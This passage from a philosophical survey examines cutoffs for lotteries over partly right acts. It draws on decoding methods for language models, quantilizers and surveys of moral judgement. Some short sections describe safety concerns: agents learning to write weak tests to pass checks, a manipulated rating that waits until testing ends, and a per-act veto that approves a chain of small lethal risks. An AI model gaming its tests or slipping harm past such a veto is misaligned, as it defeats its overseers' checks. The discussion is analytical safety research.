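Small chances accumulate, so an agent who faces similar choices again and again might set a budget for the whole series. If she wants the chance of ever performing a near-impermissible act to be at most b over n independent choices, the chance q of performing one in a single choice must satisfy

q ≤ 1 − (1 − b)^(1/n)

For a budget of 5 per cent over twenty choices, the limit is about 0.26 per cent per choice. D and E together have a 12.5 per cent chance. If the agent drops only D, E's chance is 5.4 per cent, and if she drops only E, D's chance is 7.9 per cent. Both exceed the limit, so she has to drop both acts.

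Including either act in the lottery for even one choice would exceed the budget, so recurrence isn't the reason to exclude them. Recurrence matters more for acts with lower ratings. An act rated 0.01 alongside A, B and C has a 0.57 per cent chance of being chosen, which stays within the budget over nine choices but not over ten.

The budget requires excluding D and E only if each act that stays must receive its proportional share. Without that requirement, the agent could give D a chance of 0.15 per cent and E a chance of 0.10 per cent, and the probability that she performs at least one of them over twenty choices would be just under 5 per cent. Every partly right act would keep some chance, so an agent who values full support for its own sake might well prefer this to exclusion.

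The formula does not specify how long the series is. The agent could count the choices of a day, a job or a lifetime, and over a thousand choices the limit falls to about 0.005 per cent. She could also divide the series, intentionally or not. If twenty people each make one choice and each has a fresh budget of 5 per cent, the chance that at least one of them performs a near-impermissible act can reach 64 per cent.

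Barrington notices a similar loophole in limits on individual acts. Suppose a system may not perform an act that is certain to kill someone. It could instead perform a series of n acts, each with a 1/n probability of killing someone. With a hundred acts, each carries a 1 per cent risk, which the system may be allowed to take. If the risks are independent, the chance that somebody dies is 63 per cent, and the expected number of deaths is still one. Barrington proposes making the rounding finer as the system takes more risk, so that an act that was permissible at the start of the series may be forbidden later.

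For a lottery, the equivalent is a running total of the chances the agent has already taken. This closes the loophole for a single agent but makes her choices depend on her history. She might use the whole 5 per cent on the first choice, leave none for the other nineteen, and so treat two people with identical claims differently because one came to her later.

The right choice can also depend on whether the agent makes her choices one at a time or together. Joe Horton used this to argue against the relevance view in 2018, and Hart (2025), in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, restates the argument with hospital wards. A director who must choose between one dying patient and five people about to lose a limb should help the five, because losing a limb is relevant to death and five lost limbs outweigh one death. If she must choose between a hundred people facing paraplegia and a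 thousand about to lose a finger, she should help the thousand. If the hospital then merges the wards, she can help either the dying patient and the hundred, or the five and the thousand. Hart thinks she should now help the dying patient and the hundred, which reverses both separate verdicts.

Hart shows that no version of the relevance view can avoid such reversals, but he denies that they are damaging. In the merged case, the director can set the lost limbs against paraplegia, which is closer to them in strength than death is. Nothing then outweighs the death, and the death makes the fingers irrelevant. Horton had objected that the right answer would depend on something as trivial as whether an agent's arms were long enough to press two buttons at once. Hart answers that arm length doesn't matter, because two choices count as one decision only if they interact, for example because choosing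 an option in one restricts the options in the other.

Tomlin (2017), in *On Limited Aggregation*, argues that the relevance view violates plausible consistency constraints, and Mann responds in *The relevance view*. Horton also argues against the view, using cases that involve risk and several decisions. Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, replies that the same arguments can be made using cases without risk, and that they depend on doubtful principles about choice over time.

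Cuts by rating have their own version of the merging problem. Suppose that the agent faces the five-act menu twice and rates each pair of acts by the average of the two ratings. Doing A today and D tomorrow has a rating of 0.475, which is above the threshold of 0.20 set by a relative cutoff of 0.25. If she draws once from the pairs that pass, she has a 45 per cent chance of performing D or E at least once. If she cuts and draws separately for each choice, she has no chance of performing either. Hart's test gives the sensible answer that she should make the cut separately in each choice, because the two choices do not restrict each other. The test is less help with the length of a series, because twenty unrelated choices do not restrict one another until the agent adopts a budget that links them.

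### How uncertain the rating is

An agent who trusts some ratings more than others can demand a wider margin for the doubtful ones. If e(i) is the standard deviation of her likely error about act i, she keeps the act if and only if

r(i) ≥ k × e(i)

and she can derive k from how she compares two mistakes. Suppose that performing an entirely wrong act is nine times as bad as passing over a slightly right one. She should then drop an act when the chance that it is entirely wrong exceeds one in ten. If her errors follow a bell curve, this makes k about 1.3. E stays as long as the standard deviation of her error is below about 0.078, and D stays as long as it is below about 0.117.

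This is the best motivated of the four formulas, because k comes from a moral comparison that people can discuss. But it penalizes unfamiliar acts. If B's error were 0.40, the rule would exclude B even though the agent's best guess is that B is half right, yet it would keep a familiar act rated 0.05 with an error of 0.03. Over time, the agent might confine herself to acts she already knows how to judge. Investigating an excluded act can restore it, so the rule works better for an agent who has time to learn more before she draws.

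The unreliability may also lie in a moral theory rather than in one act's rating. In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2025) argue that circumstances should change each theory's weight. Like the firefighting robot in the fanaticism example, their robot FROBO has time for only one of two rooms. The left room has insulin, which a blockade has made scarce, and the right room has an unconscious patient. FROBO starts with a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology. Its small computer can't reliably predict whether the blockade will last, so its utilitarian assessment of the left room deserves less trust. Szabo and Modgil multiply utilitarianism's weight for that room by 0.1 and rescale, which gives utilitarianism about 0.13 and deontology 0.87. The weights for the right room do not change.

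They do not allow a multiplier of zero because they don't want circumstances to invalidate a theory completely. Context can therefore make a theory's influence tiny but cannot remove it, which resembles full support for theories. An agent who wanted a cut would have to add her own threshold.

Adjusting the weights separately for each act can also, surprisingly, lead FROBO to choose an act that ranks lower under every theory it considers. In another version of the case, FROBO has credence 0.6 in act utilitarianism and 0.4 in two-level utilitarianism, which uses rules where it has them and calculations elsewhere. The left room scores 1 and the right 0 under act utilitarianism, and they score 4 and 3 under two-level utilitarianism. For the left room, both assessments depend on unreliable calculations, so both weights shrink by the same factor and rescaling returns them to 0.6 and 0.4. For the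 right room, only act utilitarianism depends on such calculations, so two-level utilitarianism gets 0.87 of the weight. The weighted averages are 2.2 for the left room and 2.61 for the right, so FROBO goes right.

This violates the weak Pareto principle, which is equivalent to the Dominance condition in Peterson's argument from Arrow's theorem. A gradualist who treated these scores as ratings and kept only acts within 90 per cent of the best would drop the room that both theories prefer.

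Szabo and Modgil think the violation is acceptable and compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every subgroup reverses in the total. At Berkeley, by their account, women had higher admission rates than men in each department but a lower rate overall, because more of them applied to departments that admitted few people. The comparison explains the arithmetic but does not justify the choice, because an overall admission rate summarises what happened to different groups of applicants, whereas FROBO has to pick a room, and the right-hand room is not better under any theory it takes seriously. The reversal disappears if FROBO uses one set of weights for both rooms, since the left-hand room then ranks higher whatever the weights are. A gradualist who wants the weights of theories to depend on context would do better to adjust them once per choice and apply them to every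 option.

### Who sets the line and who can check it

A context-dependent cut can protect people from lethal acts better than a cut by rating, but an act's chance of being chosen still jumps at the threshold. If the gravity of the doctor's operation fell from 0.51 to 0.50, its threshold would fall to 0.25 and its chance would jump from zero to 25 per cent. A context-dependent cut also requires someone to choose more numbers. A fixed threshold needs one, but the gravity formula needs a constant and two scores for every act, and the repetition budget needs a tolerable risk and a length for the series.

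The arbitrary choice therefore moves into the function that sets the cutoff, although some of the new choices are easier to defend than a bare cutoff of 0.2, because people can argue about how much worse it is to perform a wrong act than to miss a slightly right one, or about whether a harm is reversible. But a function that is too flexible can justify anything. Szabo and Modgil prove that, under both of their methods for adjusting weights, some set of contextual factors will turn any starting credences into any other credences, separately for each act. Someone who could choose the factors after seeing the options could therefore always find a set that supported the act she wanted. Szabo and Modgil do not claim that agents ought to use either method.

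Exclusion makes an agent easier to audit, because a single performance of an excluded act proves that she broke her rule. If she was instead supposed to perform E one time in twenty, a single performance of E proves nothing. An auditor checking a fixed threshold needs to know only the act and its rating, but a context-dependent threshold also requires the scores for gravity, reversibility and uncertainty as they stood before the draw, and a record of the risks that the agent had already taken.

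Drechsler and Plump deal with part of this problem by keeping the ethical properties and their priorities in a table, separate from the program that applies them. Anyone can inspect the table, and an institution that gives privacy a higher priority can change that entry without changing the program. If the designers also keep dated versions of the table, an auditor can tell which priorities applied when the program made a decision. But the program does not check the descriptions it receives. If another component describes a manipulative message as harmless, the program will approve the message, and even a perfect record of the decision will contain the same mistake.

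Barrington suggests dividing an AI system into a part that proposes acts and a part that vetoes those with unacceptable risks. A gradualist could put the lottery after the veto, and an auditor could test the veto separately by submitting dangerous proposals to it. But the system would learn what to veto through training, so there might be no table to inspect. The auditor would also have to test sequences of proposals, since a veto that considers each act by itself would approve all hundred acts that each carry a 1 per cent risk of killing someone.

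## Experiments on truncated random choice in AI systems

Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which an AI system chooses among partly right acts by lottery and a researcher varies the cutoff for including an act. Such an experiment would not be hard to set up. The researcher could give a simulated agent a few dozen moral choices, deliberately misrate some of the acts, and compare full support with cutoffs of different strictness.

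Existing simulations of machine ethics don't vary the support of a lottery. Ecoffet and Lehman's agents follow a single policy that compromises among their moral theories. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) presents a program that plans sequences of acts under several moral theories. Its test case involves two people, Hal and Carla, and the theories include Hal's egoism, Carla's altruism, an absolute ban on stealing, and a rule that allows stealing with compensation. The main results concern computing time, which tended to rise with the number of moral considerations.

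The closest experimental evidence comes from language models, which usually produce text by random choice. Engineers have compared several ways of cutting off the least likely options.

### Cutting the tail of a word distribution

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and a decoding rule selects one. Greedy decoding always selects the most probable token, like the maximising rule. Pure sampling draws from the whole distribution, like a rule with full support.

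Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, found that both methods work badly for open-ended writing. They tested the methods on GPT-2 Large, a tiny model by today's standards, along with two kinds of cut. Top-k sampling keeps a set number of the most probable tokens. Nucleus sampling, or top-p, applies the cumulative cutoff to tokens. They generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each method.

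| Method | Perplexity | Self-similarity | Passages stuck in a loop | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 12.38 | 0.31 | 0.28% | – |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 0.50 | 73.66% | – |
| Pure sampling | 22.73 | 0.28 | 0.22% | 0.67 |
| Top-k, 40 tokens | 6.88 | 0.39 | 0.78% | 0.19 |
| Top-k, 640 tokens | 13.82 | 0.32 | 0.28% | 0.94 |
| Nucleus, 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.32 | 0.36% | 0.97 |

Perplexity measures how improbable the text is under the model, and self-similarity measures how much the passages resemble one another. The aim is to match human text on both measures. The combined score reflects people's judgements of how typical a passage looks and how well a statistical test can tell it from human writing, and a higher score is better.

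Holtzman and colleagues attribute the failure of pure sampling to an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens, which are individually improbable but together come up too often. This is the same problem as the crowded menu, made worse because a draw is repeated for every token. If the tail has 5 per cent of the probability at each step, a passage of 200 tokens will avoid it only about once in 28,000 attempts. A strange token also becomes part of the context for everything after it, so one bad draw makes later ones more likely.

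Greedy decoding fails for a reason that has no clear counterpart in ethics. Each time the model repeats a phrase, another repetition becomes more probable, so the model keeps repeating it. Repetition makes a paragraph worse, but an agent who rescues a drowning child at every opportunity does nothing wrong by repeating herself. This failure therefore doesn't count against the maximising rule.

The results for top-k do carry over to moral choice, at least as a warning against keeping a fixed number of options. A small k makes the text bland when hundreds of tokens would be reasonable, while a large k lets in unsuitable tokens when only one or two would be reasonable, and rescaling then increases the unsuitable tokens' probabilities. An agent who always kept the best three acts would drop D and E from the five-act menu, but would keep E if her only options were A and E.

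When Holtzman and colleagues first applied the combined measure to top-k and nucleus sampling, both scored nearly zero, although people liked the text, because a cut gives no probability to most of what a human might write. They therefore scored text from a mixture that gave the cut distribution a weight of 0.9 and the original a weight of 0.1. The 0.97 in the table belongs to this mixture, which makes the tail rare without excluding it, so the score supports near-exclusion as well as it supports cutting. On the five-act menu, the same mixture with a fixed threshold of 0.2 would leave D with a chance of 0.75 per cent and E with 0.5 per cent.

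Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, offer an explanation of why cuts work. They prove that dropping tokens below some probability threshold can guarantee that every remaining token has a true probability above zero. As in the argument from mistaken ratings, if the model's errors are small enough, a token with a high estimate cannot have a true probability of zero. They also developed a method that needs no threshold and instead uses a known source of error, a limit on the distributions that the model's last layer can express, to prove that particular tokens have a true probability above zero. In their tests, this method did better than threshold methods on open-ended text generated with close to greedy decoding. A moral agent who knew why her ratings went wrong might likewise keep a low-rated act if she could show that it had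 something in its favour.

### The dispute over min-p

The relative cutoff has a counterpart called min-p. In *Turning Up the Heat*, Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024) recommend dropping every token whose probability is below 5 or 10 per cent of the most probable token's. They designed min-p for high temperatures. Temperature controls how evenly the model spreads probability across tokens. A temperature of 1 leaves the distribution unchanged, and higher values flatten it.

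In one of their examples, a model predicts the word after "refraction, reflection, and dispersion of" in a sentence about rainbows. "Light" has a probability of 98.3 per cent at temperature 1 and 34.4 per cent at temperature 3. At the higher temperature, nucleus sampling raises it only to 38.2 per cent and keeps "water" and "moisture" as options. Min-p keeps only "light", at 80.9 per cent, and "sunlight", at 19.1 per cent.

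The benchmark results show the same pattern. With Llama 3.1 70B on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, min-p at 0.1 scored 41.5 per cent at temperature 1 and nucleus sampling at 0.9 scored 40.6. At temperature 2, min-p scored 33.0 and nucleus sampling 7.8. With the smaller Mistral 7B, Nguyen and colleagues' main test model, min-p's GPQA scores stayed between 24 and 30 per cent at every temperature in the main comparison. Guessing among four answers would score 25 per cent, so the Mistral results can show that nucleus sampling collapsed but are little evidence that min-p preserved any knowledge.

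Stricter cuts helped most when the distribution was flattest. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Llama 3.1 70B at temperature 3 solved 6 per cent with min-p at 0.05 and 61 per cent with min-p at 0.2. At temperature 0.7 it solved 92 to 94 per cent whatever the cut, so the stricter cut was mostly repairing damage done by the high temperature.

This suggests that a gradualist whose lottery gives poor acts too much weight can sharpen the lottery instead of cutting acts from it. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares every probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. On the five-act menu, this gives A a 57 per cent chance and D and E together just under 3 per cent. The average degree of rightness rises from 0.56 to 0.65, which is higher than under the fixed threshold of 0.2, and all five acts stay in the lottery. However, the odds no longer match the ratings, because A is 1.6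 times as right as B but 2.56 times as likely.

Nguyen and colleagues also asked people to judge short stories by Llama 3 70B. The 54 of 70 participants who passed attention checks rated sets of three stories from 1 to 10 for quality and diversity. In the settings meant to give more diverse text, min-p averaged 8.02 for quality at temperature 1, against 7.67 for nucleus sampling and 7.96 for pure sampling. At temperature 3, the averages were 7.57, 7.11 and 6.83, respectively. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that min-p was better in both quality and diversity.

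Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, reanalysed these data and disagreed. The original version of the min-p paper left out the scores for pure sampling, a third of the participants' data. It also pooled all the settings into one statistical test, including one in which nucleus sampling used a poorly chosen cutoff. Schaeffer and colleagues instead ran twelve tests comparing min-p with each of the other methods on quality and diversity at three temperatures. Min-p was significantly better in five. But twelve independent tests at the 5 per cent level have a 46 per cent chance of producing at least one false positive. After a correction for this, only min-p's advantage in quality over pure sampling at temperature 3 remained significant.

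They also tested whether min-p had done better only because it was tuned more. They ran GSM8K on nine models in two versions each, basic and further-trained, with 31 temperatures and six settings for each type of cut, and compared the best score each method reached with the same number of attempts. In a blog post with the same title, Schaeffer (2025) reports that the method made little difference for 15 of the 18 versions and that nucleus sampling did better on the other three. When they repeated the test with a different prompt format, min-p did better on two Gemma 2 models.

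The min-p team accepted some of the criticism. They added the missing scores, withdrew a claim that 54,000 software repositories used min-p, and ran a second study with human judges. They said the software in their first study had applied the temperature after the cut, which weakens the cut's effect, and that the new study reinforced their findings. They also cite independent replications of the benchmark results at medium and high temperatures. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that min-p led in the new study only in conditions where it scored lower than it did elsewhere. Both sides could be right about the data, because min-p may well be better at high temperatures even if a user who wants the best text may have no reason to use them.

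The dispute suggests that the type of cut matters when the probability is spread thinly over many poor options, but matters little when the lottery already strongly favours good ones. The formal comparison also favoured the relative cutoff over the cumulative one when the probability was thinly spread. The usual settings would not suit a small moral menu. Min-p at 0.1 would put the threshold for the five-act menu at 0.08 and keep all five acts.

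### Quantilizers

AI safety researchers have studied a cut for a different purpose, to stop a system from pursuing its objective too hard. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the underlying intuition that finding a way to cheat an objective takes more optimisation than finding the behaviour the designers wanted. A system that optimises only moderately might therefore do useful work without finding the cheat.

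In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, which puts this idea into practice. It needs an estimate of each act's usefulness and a base distribution P, which gives the probability of each act under a source of behaviour the designers trust, such as a competent person. The quantilizer ranks the acts by estimated usefulness, keeps the top acts that together have a fraction q of the base probability, and picks one at random in proportion to its probability under P. With q = 0.1, it chooses as the trusted person would if limited to the tenth of her behaviour with the highest estimated usefulness.

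The appeal of this rule is a guarantee about harms that nobody has thought of. Because the acts that stay have a total base probability of q, rescaling multiplies their probabilities by at most 1/q. If Q is the new distribution, then for every act x

Q(x) ≤ P(x) / q

Now let c(x) be any cost that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(x) and adding up over all acts gives

expected cost under Q ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under P

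The designers don't need to know c. If the trusted person causes a disaster once in a million acts, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 causes one at most once in 100,000 acts, even if its estimate of usefulness is completely wrong. With q = 0.001, the limit is once in 1,000 acts.

The same arithmetic applies to the moral cuts. If the acts that a cut keeps have a total probability of s under full support, the cut multiplies the expected hidden harm by at most 1/s. This bound is about 1.14 for dropping D and E from the five-act menu, which leaves 0.875, and 2.5 for choosing A every time, which leaves 0.40. Mild cuts therefore add fairly little expected harm even when the ratings are bad. But the bound compares the cut only with the original lottery, and a lottery that an agent builds from her own ratings has no record of safe behaviour. If she has overrated a terrible act, the original lottery is unsafe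 too.

Quantilizers also suggest a way to repair the cumulative cutoff. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines them so that acts tied at the boundary share the remaining probability in proportion to P. On the five-act menu with a total of 0.9, A, B and C take up 0.875 of the probability, so D gets the remaining 0.025, which becomes about 2.8 per cent after rescaling instead of 7.9 per cent. On the menu with forty extra acts, the agent no longer has to leave out eight arbitrarily, but the forty together still receive 44 per cent of the draws.

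The bound weakens if the system makes a new cut at every step of a plan. The probability of a given sequence of n acts can then grow by a factor of 1/q at each step, or (1/q)^n in total. With q = 0.5 and ten steps, a harm that arises only from the whole sequence could become 1,024 times as likely. Ranking complete plans and drawing once limits the factor to 2.

### Why a tighter cut can be less safe

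Suppose the base distribution contains a thousand equally likely acts. One is disastrous, but the system mistakenly rates it highest. Sampling from the base distribution selects this act once in 1,000 draws on average. The chance is 1 per cent with q = 0.1 and 10 per cent with q = 0.01, and with q = 0.001 the system performs it every time. The average estimated usefulness also rises each time q is lowered, so the system appears to its designers to be improving.

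*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the setting as a knob that appears to improve performance while increasing the risk, until the system fails, possibly without warning. Designers can't rely on tightening the cut gradually and stopping at the first sign of trouble. At q = 0.1 in the example, someone who tested the system twenty times would have an 82 per cent chance of not seeing the disaster.

Moral ratings have the same weakness. Suppose the agent again adds the entirely wrong act F to the five-act menu and mistakenly rates it 0.85. The table shows the effect of tightening a relative cutoff.

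| Rule | Chance of F | Average rating, as she estimates it | Actual average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full support | 30% | 0.65 | 0.39 |
| Relative cutoff 0.25 | 33% | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Relative cutoff 0.55 | 40% | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Relative cutoff 0.9 | 52% | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| Maximising rule | 100% | 0.85 | 0 |

Her estimate keeps improving as the cut gets stricter. The actual average improves slightly at first, because the mild cut removes D and E, and then falls as F's probability in the lottery grows.

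This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes a worse guide once people select for it. *Embedded Agency* distinguishes four forms of the law, which appear roughly one after another as optimisation becomes more powerful. The mildest is a statistical effect in which the highest of many uncertain ratings tends to be an overestimate. In the most severe form, somebody who benefits from a high rating manipulates it. A manipulator has a reason to wait until testing is over, so a system can pass its tests with a mild cut and fail later with a strict one.

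How strict the cutoff should be depends on how wrong the ratings might be, and researchers have no general method for finding that out. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies agents whose reward signal may be false. It includes quantilising agents but treats their threshold as given, and it leaves open when an agent could adjust that threshold through experience.

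*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes experimental support for a different way of limiting optimisation. Language-model agents first wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. An agent that learns from the final result can learn to write weak tests because they are easy to pass. The researchers prevented this cheating by never letting the agent learn from both steps together and by having an overseer reward tests that looked useful. The experiment did not involve cutting a lottery, so it supports the general idea of limiting optimisation but does not show what value q should have.

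### Options that an optimiser cannot rank

Quantilizers and word samplers both start from a complete ranking, but gradualists developed their lottery for conflicts in which no such ranking seems right. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) asks whether AI agents can recognise these conflicts. The paper is a philosophical argument and reports no experiments.

Wang calls two options incommensurable if neither is better and they are not equally good. The usual test is to improve one option slightly. If Sartre's student has no preference between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying with his mother, and still has none after learning that he could contribute slightly more to the fight, the two options were not equally good. If they had been, the improvement would have made him prefer joining.

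Wang argues that most AI agents with several objectives cannot represent two options as neither equal nor one better than the other. Many of them add up the objectives with fixed weights, so one option always comes out better or the two come out equal. The planning software of a self-driving car, for instance, combines safety, comfort and progress into a single score, with weights that engineers set using test scenarios. Other programs list every option that no alternative beats on all objectives, but that list can include options that nobody would find hard to compare. In Wang's example, preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake could both appear on it.

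The odds in a lottery do not show whether a choice is hard, because an even split between two options may mean that they are equal, that the system is uncertain, or that they are incommensurable. This also limits what an experiment could show, since a record of which option a system picks does not distinguish a preference from an arbitrary choice. Wang makes the same point about studies that give moral dilemmas to language models.

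Wang's tentative solution is an agent with several sets of weights, each a permissible way of trading off the objectives. If every set ranks the same option highest, the agent prefers that option. If the sets rank different options highest, and a small improvement to one option doesn't change that, the choice is hard. Nobody has tested this design, and Wang expects it to be slower and more expensive than using a single set of weights.

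A gradualist could keep in the lottery only the acts that some permissible set of weights ranks first. She would then need no threshold for degrees of rightness, though she would have to say which weights are permissible. In the case of Alice and Bob, B scores about 0.99 on both wellbeing and equality, so it ranks first unless one of these values has more than about 99 per cent of the weight. If the permissible weights all lie between 10 and 90 per cent, the agent performs B. If one act were good only on wellbeing and the other only on equality, both would stay in the lottery.

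Wang doubts, however, that drawing lots is the right response to every hard choice. Tossing a coin to choose between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona seems fine, but it seems unfitting for Sartre's student, because a choice of that weight calls for further deliberation. Wang thinks people can often form a preference by deliberating further, even without learning new facts, and that AI agents lack the autonomy to do the same. If that is correct, an AI system that identified a hard moral choice might do better to hand it to a person than to draw lots, provided there was time.

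### Words and acts

A token's probability estimates how likely it is to come next in a text, not how good or morally right it is. In a novel about a dishonest doctor, the most probable continuation may be a lie, and a cut would make the lie more likely by removing less probable alternatives. The experiments on words show what cuts do to a distribution with many poor options at the bottom, but not whether a moral agent's own ratings have that shape.

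A bad draw is also less serious in text generation than in a moral lottery. A writer can delete an odd word, and a reader who dislikes one story in three gives the set a 7 instead of an 8. The language-model studies therefore report averages over many passages or questions. Someone who truncates a moral lottery for safety cares about the rare draw that opens the dam, and an average can improve while that draw becomes more likely, as in the second row of the table with F.

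For AI systems that act by writing, such as an agent that types commands into a computer, cutting words is also different from cutting acts. Suppose the agent can write either "I will wait" or "I will delete the files". The first two words are the same, so no cut can separate the acts until the third. If "delete" passes the cut there, the remaining words may each be almost certain, so later cuts would not stop the command. The agent could also word the deletion in many ways, and a cut might remove only some of them. To exclude the act, the system would have to rate the complete command before carrying it out.

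## Studies of how people rate and choose partly right acts

An agent who drops every act rated below 0.2 must be able to tell an act rated 0.15 from one rated 0.25. People may not be able to do this, or may not make intermediate moral judgements at all. In 2022 Peterson published three surveys on whether people make such judgements. He questioned 715 and then 578 engineering ethics students at Texas A&M, who took part for course credit, and 182 US citizens who had voted in the 2016 election and received about three dollars each for taking part.

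### Intermediate verdicts

Some respondents read short stories and said whether what the person did was right, wrong, "right to some degree, but also wrong to some degree", or outside morality. In one story, Adam breaks the speed limit to get his wife to hospital. She is in severe pain, but he knows her life is not in danger. In another, an airline captain whose engines are malfunctioning tells the passengers that bad weather has closed their airport. The table gives the percentage who chose the intermediate answer. For three of the stories, Peterson also gave some of the voters a longer wording of the answers.

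| Act | Students, 2019 | Voters, original wording | Voters, longer wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| John lies about his qualifications to get a job | 6.0 | 10.5 | 27.6 |
| Jared spends an evening helping a colleague | 2.5 | – | – |
| Adam speeds to the hospital | 69.3 | 49.5 | 12.6 |
| The captain lies to prevent panic | 71.5 | 55.8 | 19.5 |
| Josh praises a colleague's web page that he dislikes | 62.9 | – | – |
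| Miriam speeds to catch a flight | 43.0 | – | – |

More than 91 per cent of the students called John's lie wrong, and three quarters called Jared's help right. The students mostly kept the intermediate answer for people who broke a familiar rule for a good reason, and gave it less often for Miriam, whose reason was selfish. Only 4 per cent of the 2019 students treated right and wrong as all-or-nothing throughout the survey. Peterson infers that "right" and "wrong" have degrees, because the way people use a word is normally a reliable guide to its meaning.

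The voters' answers weaken this inference. The longer version of the intermediate answer was that there were reasons for and against the act, and that on balance it was neither entirely right nor entirely wrong but a bit of each. This is closer to what gradualists believe, yet with the longer wording the share choosing the intermediate answer fell from about half to an eighth for Adam, and from more than half to a fifth for the captain. Peterson finds no obvious explanation. Perhaps many people who choose the short answer mean that the act was right in one respect and wrong in another, and give a plain verdict once the question asks for one on balance. Thomas Schmidt and Roger Crisp could accept all these answers without accepting degrees of rightness.

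Peterson rejects this interpretation. When he asked students in general terms about lying that has the best consequences, 84 per cent of one group said it was sometimes a bit right and a bit wrong. He argues that if they had been thinking of separate aspects, more of them would have said that they didn't know or that nobody could assess the question. But a respondent who was thinking of separate aspects might well choose "a bit right and a bit wrong" to express her view. The longer wording tests the interpretation more directly, and for Adam and the captain the result supports Peterson's critics. The interpretation does not explain John's case, where the intermediate answer became more popular.

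John's case matters most for a cut, because nearly everyone calls his lie wrong and a cut would remove acts of that sort. About a tenth of the voters thought that something could be said for the lie under one wording, and more than a quarter did under the other. Whether people judge a bad act entirely wrong or almost entirely wrong seems to depend partly on the answers a researcher offers them, and a rule with full support treats those two verdicts very differently.

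People also express intermediate verdicts less often in their own words than when they choose from a list. Peterson told half of the voters about Anouska, who pressures her 80-year-old father into having a COVID vaccination and exaggerates its benefits, and asked them to respond in a few sentences. About 16 per cent reached a gradualist conclusion, such as "It's a little right and a little wrong", while 29 per cent wrote something too ambiguous to classify. Among the voters who chose from a list, 46.5 per cent picked the intermediate answer. Peterson suggests that the list may help people articulate a view they already hold, although he admits the results for the longer wording count against this.

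Respondents also rated their agreement, from 1 to 7, with a statement that moral rightness and wrongness come in degrees. The average ratings in the three surveys were 5.7, 5.4 and 5.4, compared with 5.7 to 6.2 for a similar statement about colours and 2.2 to 2.7 for one about mathematical truth. However, the moral statement added that the boundary between right and wrong is not always sharp. Someone could agree with that because she thinks "right" is vague, and Peterson himself distinguishes vagueness from gradualism. Respondents were also less willing to say that scientific evidence comes in degrees (4.2 to 4.8), although that claim is much less controversial. The scores therefore probably reflect more than respondents' beliefs about degrees.

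### From verdicts to amounts

These answers do not measure how right an act is. A respondent who thinks Adam's speeding is right to degree 0.95 and one who puts it at 0.05 would both choose the intermediate answer. The 69.3 per cent in the table is a proportion of students, not a degree of rightness of 0.693.

Peterson came closer to measuring amounts by asking the 2019 students to rate how similar the moral properties of two acts were. They compared pairs drawn from the six acts in the table and a seventh, in which a graduate does a few months of unpaid volunteer work. This avoids suggesting phrases like "somewhat right" to people. He then used multidimensional scaling, which arranges items as points so that the distances between them match the judged differences as closely as possible. John's lie ended up far from Jared's help and the volunteer work, with the four mixed acts in between.

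Peterson concedes that this arrangement also fits a view on which "right" and "wrong" work like "hot" and "cold". Some cold things are colder than others, but none is also a bit hot. He thinks the popularity of the intermediate answer counts against that view, but here he is relying on answers that changed with the wording. The close fit of his three-dimensional arrangement is also less impressive than it looks, because seven points in three dimensions have fifteen free coordinates to match twenty-one averages.

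An act's position between the extremes may not be its degree of rightness, because the positions have no natural zero and people's sense of difference may include how serious an act is. Suppose John's lie is at 0, the good deeds are at 1, and another act is at 0.15. The researchers then add a murder, which respondents place as far below the lie as the good deeds are above it. If the murder becomes the new zero, the act's degree rises to about 0.58 and passes a threshold of 0.2, although nobody has changed her mind about the act. On Peterson's theory, the lie and the murder could both be entirely wrong, in which case both belong at zero.

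Critics have also called similarity judgements underspecified and subjective. Verheyen and Peterson (2020) responded in *Can we Use Conceptual Spaces to Model Moral Principles?* They collected judgements about ten cases from 475 students and concluded that moral principles can be represented as regions in a space of cases. The idea comes from Peter Gärdenfors, a philosopher who represents concepts geometrically. In Peterson's version, each principle has a typical case, and any other case falls under the principle whose typical case it most resembles.

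This method sorts cases into categories. To get a number, a gradualist could collect several typical right acts and several typical wrong ones, pair each right act with each wrong one, and find the share of pairs in which the act she is judging is nearer to the right one. With five acts of each kind there are twenty-five pairs, and an act nearer to the right one in five of them has a degree of 0.20. If she adds a sixth typical right act that is very unlike the judged act, the degree falls to 5/30, or 0.17, and a threshold of 0.2 excludes it. She would need to justify her choice of typical cases as well as her threshold. Peterson has since returned to measurement, with Gärdenfors in *How to measure value alignment in AI* (2024) and alone in *Aligning Technology with Human Values* (2025).

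A direct question would be simpler, but the answer might be too coarse. On a seven-point scale from entirely wrong to entirely right, neighbouring points are 0.17 apart. Ratings of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20 all round to the second point, so the scale could not separate D and E from an act exactly at the threshold. A finer scale would help only if people could use it consistently. In Peterson's 2019 survey, the standard deviation of agreement with the statement about moral degrees was 1.4 points, or 0.23 of the scale's length. If an agent's errors in rating acts were that large, and she thought performing an entirely wrong act was nine times as bad as missing a slightly right one, the earlier rule for uncertain ratings would put her threshold at about 0.30. That would exclude D and E but not C. The assumed errors may be too large, because the survey figure measures differences between people rather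 than one person's errors.

Averaging hundreds of ratings would remove most of the random error. But if half the raters gave an act 0 and the other half gave it 0.30, the average would be 0.15, which no one chose. An agent who used that average as the act's degree of rightness would be mistaking disagreement among the raters for a property of the act.

### Splitting in proportion to the chances

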